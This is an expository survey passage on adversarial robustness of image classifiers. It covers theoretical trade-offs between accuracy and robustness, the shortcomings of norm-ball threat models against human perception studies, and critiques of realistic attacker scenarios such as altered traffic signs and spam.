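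- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 features shrinks the noise to 0.01, a third of η. The average therefore has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on it.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 when it is −1. A classifier that uses the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. One that uses only the strong feature withstands the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, but its accuracy is only 95%.

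Combining the features in a cleverer way does not solve the problem. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier must overrule the strong feature when the weak ones contradict it. In natural data, this contradiction almost always means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the attacker can reverse the weak features so that the inputs look just like the natural contradictions, and the classifier will wrongly overrule the strong feature. Because these cases are 19 times as common, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. More training data would not help, since the proof applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the probabilities.

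The result depends on the corrupted-instance definition. After a typical attack on an input labelled +1, the strong feature still points to +1, but the weak features average −0.03. Someone who knew the exact probabilities and saw only the altered input would give odds of more than three million to one that its label was −1. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that such inputs are not proper adversarial examples, because the attack changes the correct label. The theorem is correct, but it requires an ε large enough to shift the weak features from one class's average to the other's.

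For small ε, robustness seems to reduce accuracy less. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that the distance between a robust classifier's boundary and that of the most accurate possible classifier is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε where the ideal boundary is regular enough. Their result requires a family of classifiers rich enough to include complicated boundaries, and they contrast it with earlier conflicts between accuracy and robustness found in simple families. The general theory is unfinished. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), which studies data with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, still lists an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness among its main questions.

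### What high-dimensional geometry implies

A separate argument concerns classifiers that are almost perfect. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The attacker had to stay on the sphere where the input started, so the true label could never change, and the objection to Tsipras and colleagues' task does not apply.

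One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet an attacker starting from a random point on the inner sphere could find an error at an average distance of only 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation lies in how a high-dimensional sphere distributes its surface. Choose any direction as "up". In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or about 0.045, so almost the whole surface lies close to the equator. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the surface, and suppose the errors are as far as possible from everything else, which means gathered in a cap around the pole. That cap has to extend down to a height of about 0.10 to contain 1% of the surface. Most points are therefore only about 0.10 away from an error. For an error rate μ in n dimensions,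 the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23.

Diochnos and colleagues prove a similar result for random strings of n bits, also under the error-region definition. If a classifier errs on 1% of strings, an attacker who flips about 1.17√n bits can raise the error rate to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips.

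These theorems do not apply to a classifier with no errors. For the spheres, a classifier can achieve this by assigning points less than 1.15 from the centre to the inner sphere and points farther away to the outer one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) derives a nearly perfect robust classifier for this task by a different method.

Shafahi and colleagues extend the geometric argument to images, which they treat as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, compared with 1 for a class spread evenly over it. Then for any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half the cube, a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least

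1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If U = 1 and ε = 1, this is above 99.9%, whatever the number of pixels. A distance of 1 is small in CIFAR-10's input space, where opposite corners are 55 apart.

But real photographs are far from evenly spread. If a class occupied a cube spanning half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. The formula is also weak for the ℓ∞ limits that most experiments use. At a limit of 0.1, it gives a probability below zero even for an evenly spread class, so it guarantees nothing.

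Shafahi and colleagues also show that the number of pixels is not the real cause of vulnerability. Replacing every MNIST pixel with a two-by-two block of copies quadruples the number of dimensions, but it doubles both the image's ℓ2 size and the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier. They suspect that varied, complex image classes are more vulnerable. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm.

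*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) takes a similar position. If a class is concentrated in small regions, the inevitability theorems no longer apply, but a robust classifier still needs those regions to be well separated from those of other classes. People can measure this separation.

### Measured gaps between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation in four image datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. (SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.)

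| Dataset | Smallest gap from a test image to a training image | Smallest gap between training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

A robust classifier requires gaps above 2ε, and every gap in the table exceeds that. The gap is largest relative to 2ε for Restricted ImageNet, at 18 times 2ε for the training images, and smallest for SVHN, at 1.5 times. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy.

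They then prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same. This classifier is perfectly accurate, and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. The theorem does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the classes overlap because random noise occasionally gives a member of one class the features of the other.

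The proof uses distances to every image in each class, including images nobody has taken yet. With only the training set, the nearest training image to a new photograph of a cat might well be of a dog. So the theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but gives no way to learn it. The measured gaps are minimum distances between particular images, so adding images can only shrink them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution, but conclude that the conflict seen in practice comes from current training methods.

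That conclusion seems reasonable for these datasets at these values of ε if the true label is constant in the ball, though people do not always agree that it is. When the label is constant, the three definitions coincide wherever the model classifies the original image correctly, and the perfect classifier no longer fails any of them.

### Why a robust classifier may need more data

Even if robust classifiers exist, training might fail to find them because there are too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analyse a task with two bell-shaped clusters, centred on θ and −θ. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples.

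Suppose θ has 10,000 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single example from the positive class as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 coordinates. A new positive example scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

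The noise in the weights helps the attacker because it does not cancel. As in the weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, changing every coordinate by ε moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here the weights average about 4 in absolute size, so ε = 0.3 lowers the score by about 12,200, enough to make the classifier get most inputs wrong. If the learner instead averages 25 examples, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1. The attack then lowers the score by only about 3,500, and almost every input is still classified correctly.

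When the noise is proportional to the fourth root of the number of coordinates d, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness takes on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. They also describe a case where the extra examples aren't needed. If every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can first round its inputs, which erases small perturbations. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which may be why robustness has been easier to achieve there than on CIFAR-10.

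Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) reply in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that the extra examples need not have labels. They split the robust error into ordinary inaccuracy and instability, where the prediction changes within the ball. A learner can measure instability on any photograph without its label.

In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that guaranteeing success for every possible source of data takes at most a constant factor more examples when the classifier must be robust. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result. For linear classifiers with d inputs, the ordinary worst case already requires a number of examples proportional to d, far more than √d. Schmidt and colleagues' clusters are unusually easy for ordinary learning, and robustness removes much of that advantage without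 making the task harder than the worst case.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem also does not conflict with Gourdeau and colleagues' proof that robust learning is impossible for unrestricted data, because the two results define robustness differently. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the corrupted-instance definition, which assumes that each training example's label is correct for every input in the ball around it. Gourdeau and colleagues use the error-region definition, under which the correct labels for altered inputs remain unknown. Assuming those labels turns an impossible learning problem into one that needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

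However, the theorem does not justify ordinary adversarial training, because choosing the model with the lowest robust error on the training set can fail even when a perfectly robust model is available. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train a model on every possible subset of the examples and combine the models by majority vote. The exact procedure serves to prove a result about data, but it is impractical to run because m examples have 2ᵐ subsets.

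### The rival explanation: a clear goal that is hard to learn

Together, these results suggest an alternative to Papernot's diagnosis. The rule "keep the right label within 0.031 of each test image" is exact, even if nobody can write a policy for all valid inputs, and classifiers that satisfy it probably exist. On this view, the goal is clear enough, but current methods fail to meet it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) takes this position and stresses the amount of training data.

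Training results fit this explanation well. Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ε = 0.031. It classified about 93% of the attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of the attacked test images, so its robustness evidently generalized poorly. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can reduce this kind of gap. Adding it to a related method called TRADES cut that method's gap from 43 to 26 percentage points and raised its robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. These figures come from a fairly weak ten-step attack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

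The spheres are stronger evidence, because there the goal is completely clear. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. They could check whether each of its 500 stretching coefficients was in the range that rules out errors. Training on unlimited fresh examples put all 500 in that range, but training on one million examples left 325 outside it, even though the network made no errors on 20 million test points. In another run, they started the network with a perfect boundary, and after 1,000 training steps an attacker could find errors. Training had reduced the average loss by making the worst case worse. The task was stated correctly, but the training objective differed slightly from it.

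Computation may be a further obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists, the data are sufficient to identify it, and a non-robust classifier is easy to find. Yet the robust one cannot be found by any efficient algorithm in a broad class that learns only from statistical averages of the data. These problems are constructed, and nobody has shown that classifying photographs presents the same difficulty.

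For small norm balls around ordinary photographs, the evidence seems to favor the rival explanation, that learning is the main obstacle, over the lack of a policy. That explanation is weaker outside those balls. Robustness within 0.031 of every test image would not cover a rotated stop sign or the insurer's nearsighted patient, and in those cases there is no agreed correct answer for the classifier to learn. Tasks with a complete specification could separate the two explanations. Robust classifiers should be much easier to train on such tasks if the missing policy is the main obstacle, but attacks should keep succeeding if learning is.

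## Why a distance limit does not capture unchanged meaning

The argument that learning is the main obstacle relied on the assumption that every image within 0.031 of a CIFAR-10 photograph shows the same thing as the photograph. Where the assumption fails, a model that gives the same answer for every image within that distance is wrong about some of them. Experiments with people suggest that the assumption fails for a noticeable share of images at common limits. The limit also excludes many changes that don't alter what an image shows, such as moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel.

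### Why researchers adopted the norm ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the norm ball as a "label propagation" mechanism, since every image in it inherits the original's label. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, which allows each of an image's 3,072 numbers up to 17 different values. One label therefore covers as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. A program can search them for one that the model gets wrong, and nobody has to look at the result. (Even so, the balls around all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images together contain fewer than one in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of the possible images.)

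Researchers knew that distance was a stand-in for visual similarity. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, first define an adversarial example as visually indistinguishable from a natural one, then switch to an ℓ∞ limit because human perception is hard to define rigorously. They admit that such distances do not adequately measure how similar two images look, but hope that methods developed for the simple problem will later apply to realistic ones.

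According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and coauthors had the same hope when they introduced the ℓ∞ version in 2014. By 2018 it had not come true. The best defences were trained directly on the chosen norm, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of change.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

Suppose a handwritten 1 is a straight white stroke on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 size of √40, or about 6.3. Typical MNIST limits are 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 2 for ℓ2. A person would hardly notice the shift, but a model can be perfectly robust within both limits and still misclassify the shifted digit.

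Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The defence used adversarial training, which fits a network to training images that have been altered to fool it. The researchers treated every pixel within two steps of a bright one as part of the digit and changed only the background. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

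In a second test, they drew a line across each digit at a random angle. This attack required no knowledge of the network or its training data, and the network made an error after a median of six attempts. A line could occasionally turn one digit into another, so the background test provides clearer evidence.

Neither result surprised them, since the network's training covered only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. A larger limit would not have helped. The images with altered backgrounds were so far from the originals in every norm that a ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

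### Robustness to one norm does not carry over to another

Robustness to one kind of change can even rule out robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for Tsipras and colleagues' task, in which one strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features each lean slightly towards it. They consider two attackers:

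- The ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is enough to reverse the weak features but not the strong one.
- The ℓ1 attacker can make changes that add up to at most 2. Spread over the weak features, this achieves almost nothing, but it is enough to flip the strong feature.

Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an input labelled +1. The strong feature now usually points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input labelled −1, the features point the same way. The two altered inputs have identical probability distributions, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer is wrong for one of them. The same holds with the labels swapped. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is therefore wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

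Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They stress that real data are much more complicated than this task, so they also trained networks on photographs. A CIFAR-10 network that they trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 scored as follows:

| What the attacker may do to each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255 | 71.0% |
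| Either that or an ℓ1 change of up to 2000/255 | 16.4% |
| Either the ℓ∞ change or a rotation of up to 30° with a shift of up to 3 pixels | 8.7% |

Training on both kinds of change recovered most of the loss. Accuracy rose to 61.1% in the second case and 65.7% in the third. In the second case, which combined ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, the best possible figure would have been 66.2%, the score of the weaker of two specialised networks. The conflict therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, much less than in the theorem's worst case.

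However, a network that resists each kind of change separately can still fail when an attacker combines them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller ℓ∞ change, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same mixture reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Robustness to all three norms at once was surprisingly hard to achieve on MNIST, where the best network reached only about 50%. Part of the cause was gradient masking, where a network's gradients stop guiding an attacker even though the errors remain. The networks had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an ℓ∞ change cannot raise them past the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 change can raise a few of them well past it, but the network's response is flat up to that point, so an attacker cannot use gradients to find the errors beyond it. Attacks that do not use gradients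 found them.

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) treats training on a single type of perturbation as a form of overfitting. It conjectures that a network needs to be trained on every type, but not on all of them at once, which would make it practical to train on more types. Someone still has to list the types, though, and no existing list covers every change that preserves a photograph's content.

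### Changes of meaning inside the ball

The opposite error is harder to spot because a model that makes it scores better. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used an automated method to look for small changes to MNIST digits that would alter which digit a person sees.

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
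2. Slightly rotate and shift the training images of other digits, and find the one closest to the 8.
3. Move the 8 towards that image as far as the limit allows.

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original.

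| ℓ∞ limit | Automated changes that succeeded | Changes by hand that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certificate, a proof that no change within a distance limit alters the network's label. The proof covered 87% of the MNIST test digits at a limit of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people chose only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is mathematically correct, and it guarantees the original digit's label, as the corrupted-instance definition requires. Under the error-region definition, however, many of the guaranteed labels are wrong.

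Undefended networks did better on these images than adversarially trained ones. Among the digits that people had relabelled at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. The number of images is small, but networks trained with a larger ε consistently agreed with people less often.

This excessive stability does not reduce ordinary test accuracy, because MNIST's digits are all centred and straightened, and the dataset contains no images like the altered ones. A network can therefore rely on crude features. For example, the number of bright pixels is presumably a poor way to recognise an 8 in general, but it works fairly well on MNIST and is robust to ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made networks' labels match people's more often, though still less often than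 the undefended network's did.

Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart, so balls with a radius of 0.3 around them do not overlap. But Tramèr and colleagues found images inside those balls that people read as a different digit. The distances between collected images therefore do not establish how people would read the images in between.

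Larger photographs have the same problem. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. An ℓ2 limit large enough to allow the noise therefore also allows a change that replaces the object in the photograph.

### Photographs that no longer fit their labels

MNIST limits are unusually generous, so the more important case is CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why robustness there was still far from perfect after a decade of work. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the resulting loss, a measure of error:

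L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. Converted to accuracy, the formula predicts that robustness levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Their best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. They estimated that getting close to the limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

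To find out where the remaining 10% comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the image now seemed to show another class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

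If people would correctly classify all the altered images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this closely matches the predicted limit. The match is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are a weak basis for a human benchmark, and the prediction extrapolates far beyond any network the team trained.

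Invalid images account for only 727 of the network's 2,629 errors, or 28%. On most of the images the network misclassified, the right answer was still visible. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. For today's CIFAR-10 networks, the larger obstacle is still learning, but a network close to the predicted limit would fail mostly on images whose labels were wrong.

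### Human perception as the standard

An obvious fix is to allow any change that leaves people's answers the same. This requires a standard way of asking them, since their answers depend on the conditions. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people altered photographs for about 63 milliseconds each. The researchers had designed the changes, of up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, to fool ten networks at once.

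People made more mistakes on these images than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the same perturbation was added upside down, so noise alone does not explain the effect. When neither available answer was right, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane, people tended to choose the one the perturbation favoured. But with unlimited time they generally recognised the images correctly, so Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the perturbations had fooled hurried viewers without changing the true class.

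Much smaller changes can sway people who take their time. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants pairs of nearly identical images side by side. A pair might be two versions of a photograph of an omelette, one altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as something else. Participants were then asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 brightness levels, they chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to design the changes did so 85.3% of the time.

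The effect was reliable across hundreds of participants, but tiny. When asked what a single image showed, people made few errors even at 16 levels. The perturbations influenced a forced comparison without changing the label.

Psychologists disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) suggests that people may miss some perturbations because their eyesight is limited, not because they recognise objects better. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell almost to chance after controlling for details such as which images and answer options were used.

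The largest effects on people come from attacks on robust networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used an adversarially trained network to design ℓ2 changes of size 30 to photographs with 150,528 numbers each, which is about 20 brightness levels per number if spread evenly. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original photograph, and the researchers could steer them to a chosen animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. Random changes of the same size and changes designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect on people.

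Whether a change of size 30 preserves an image's content therefore depends on the change's direction, which a norm does not measure. This also makes Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images seem less accidental. As networks become more robust, the changes that still fool them tend to fool people too, so the share of invalid images in a benchmark may grow.

The same experiment provides some of the best evidence for norm balls. The network was trained only on changes of up to size 3, yet its weaknesses resembled people's at ten times that size. Training on a crude measure had brought the network closer to human perception, even for changes well outside the ball.

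### Could a better distance replace the norm?

One modest improvement is to choose ε by experiment. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reported that people's ability to recognize altered MNIST digits dropped sharply once more than roughly 14% of the pixels had been changed. Such a test can prevent an absurdly large limit, but shifting an image by one pixel would still count as a large change under the distance measure.

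A learned perceptual distance might capture unchanged meaning. It compares two images by the internal features that a trained network computes from them, adjusted to match people's judgements of which images look alike. A good distance of this kind would place the shifted digit close to the original and the pineapple far from the goldfinch.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance perfectly aligned with human labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if any two images of the same class are closer to each other than either is to an image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify images without error by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

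The proof does not rule out distances that are imperfect but useful. A benchmark needs only a weaker property, that every image within the limit keeps its label, and a very small ℓ∞ limit comes close to meeting this requirement. Learned distances have the same practical problem as reference networks in verification. They are themselves trained networks, so an attacker may be able to find two images that are close under the learned distance even though people see different objects in them.

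Recent measurements suggest that current networks are still far from human perception. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random static and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident, and then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied:

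d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. Many of the images that the network classified as cats with high confidence looked like noise to people. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower d, but even for the most robust networks, d was far higher than for photographs.

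Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks cannot become robust until the two figures match. The correlation supports a link but does not show that the dimensions must match. The comparison is also uneven because the human figure comes only from natural photographs, yet people would still recognise a cat under faint static, which can vary in all 3,072 directions. A firmer conclusion is that networks that score well inside norm balls still give confident, meaningless answers to a vast number of inputs outside them.

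### Necessary for tiny changes, but not sufficient

A partial specification is worth enforcing if every correct system satisfies it and satisfying it prevents real harm. For changes of one or two brightness levels, robustness comes close to meeting the first condition. People almost always give the same answer before and after such a change, so a classifier that changes its answer is faulty, except on the rare photograph already on the border between two classes.

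The first condition is doubtful at the perturbation sizes used in benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues found that an attack not designed to mislead people changed about 7% of the test images so much that they no longer matched their labels. On MNIST at 0.4, a person with an image editor could do the same to most of the images. A correct classifier would have to change its answer on those images, so a perfect score at these limits would be evidence that the classifier was getting them wrong.

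Robustness in a norm ball fails the second condition for every ε if the attacker can rotate the image, draw on it or fill in the background.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which would make a high score easier to interpret. But the set of invalid images depends on the network under attack, so people would have to inspect the altered images for each new network. The norm ball became popular because it made this inspection unnecessary.

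## What real attackers can do

Robustness inside a norm ball protects a system only from attackers who have to stay inside the ball. In their 2018 critique of the norm ball, Gilmer and colleagues looked for such attackers by examining what an attacker could submit to real products and services. They found plenty of attackers with a reason to fool a classifier, but none who needed the change to be invisible.

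### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues call the set of inputs open to an attacker the action space, and they distinguish five kinds:

| Action space | What the attacker may submit |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that a person cannot tell |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a genuine input |
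| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all |

Pirated broadcasts are an example of content-preserving change. A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, while a classifier is used to detect copies of the broadcast so they can be shut down. The pirate has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate a badly cropped picture. Real pirates do crop their streams, and some film a television screen.

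As an example of non-suspicious input, suppose a building has banned a group of people, and cameras compare every visitor with photographs of its members. Guards watch for covered faces and odd behaviour, but don't know what the members look like. The group only needs to get one member inside, and that member can wear any disguise that passes for a real face. The guards never see the undisguised face, so the disguise can differ from it by any amount.

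Spam is content-constrained. A spam message has to deliver its advertisement, but the spammer can write it from scratch, or compose an image that contains the text. There is no original message that it has to resemble. (Malware belongs here too, since a malicious program only has to keep working.)

A thief trying to get past the face-recognition lock on a stolen phone has the most freedom, because nobody is watching and the thief can hold anything up to the camera. People had already fooled the iPhone X's face lock by the time Gilmer and colleagues wrote their paper.

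They found no compelling case that required an indistinguishable change. Subtlety often helps, because it makes an attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or start from a different input. Attacks on voice assistants come fairly close to requiring subtlety. An attacker might hide an order to unlock the door in a television advertisement, which would have to sound innocent to anyone in the room. This works only if the device doesn't confirm the order aloud, and the attacker could still compose the whole advertisement instead of slightly altering an existing one.

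Gilmer and colleagues surveyed well over fifty defence papers, and nearly all of them let the attacker change a randomly drawn input only within a small norm limit. Of the five action spaces, this is closest to the one that allows only indistinguishable changes.

### The stop sign

A common motivating example in those papers is a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against any classifier.

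Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing and false signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions that need a sign have none, and shops sell T-shirts with speed limit signs printed on them. A car that can cope with a missing stop sign has some protection when its classifier overlooks one. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misses ordinary signs more often could make the car less safe.

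A fallen sign is easy to notice and repair, but a few odd stickers might stay up for weeks, so stealth has some value to the attacker. Even so, stickers can be large and visible without worrying anyone, which means a small limit on the perturbation's norm still describes the attacker badly.

Stickers also work less reliably on real cars than on research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. They designed the stickers using publicly available classifiers, as an outsider would have to. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public classifier, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Some attacks, however, worked every time on a particular car and sign.

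One likely cause is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments, and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides the sign only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time.

Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because the attack only has to succeed once. If it has an independent 10% chance of succeeding at each of ten moments, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In line with this, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes images that made commercial cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of test drives. An ordinary copy of the sign would presumably have done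 the same, so an attacker has reason to design such an image only if people mustn't recognise it as a sign.

Other popular examples have similar problems. A driver who alters a number plate to confuse a traffic camera may only cause a person to review the photograph, so a spray that spoils every photograph is more useful. Someone who alters a cheque so that a cash machine misreads the amount still has to get past the bank's staff. A traditional forgery could fool both the machine and the staff.

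### The test set attack

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. All the defences they surveyed were vulnerable to this because all of them made some errors on ordinary test data.

Many defences make the attack easier by lowering ordinary accuracy. Suppose an undefended classifier gets 5% of ordinary images wrong and a defended one gets 13% wrong. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average to find an error in the first, but only about 8 in the second. With a limit of ten attempts, the chance of finding at least one error rises from 40% to 75%.

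Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs, carried out this attack for fun. They fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without expertise in machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume that losing ordinary accuracy makes a system less secure, unless they can show otherwise. A classifier should be easier to attack when it gets more of the available inputs wrong.

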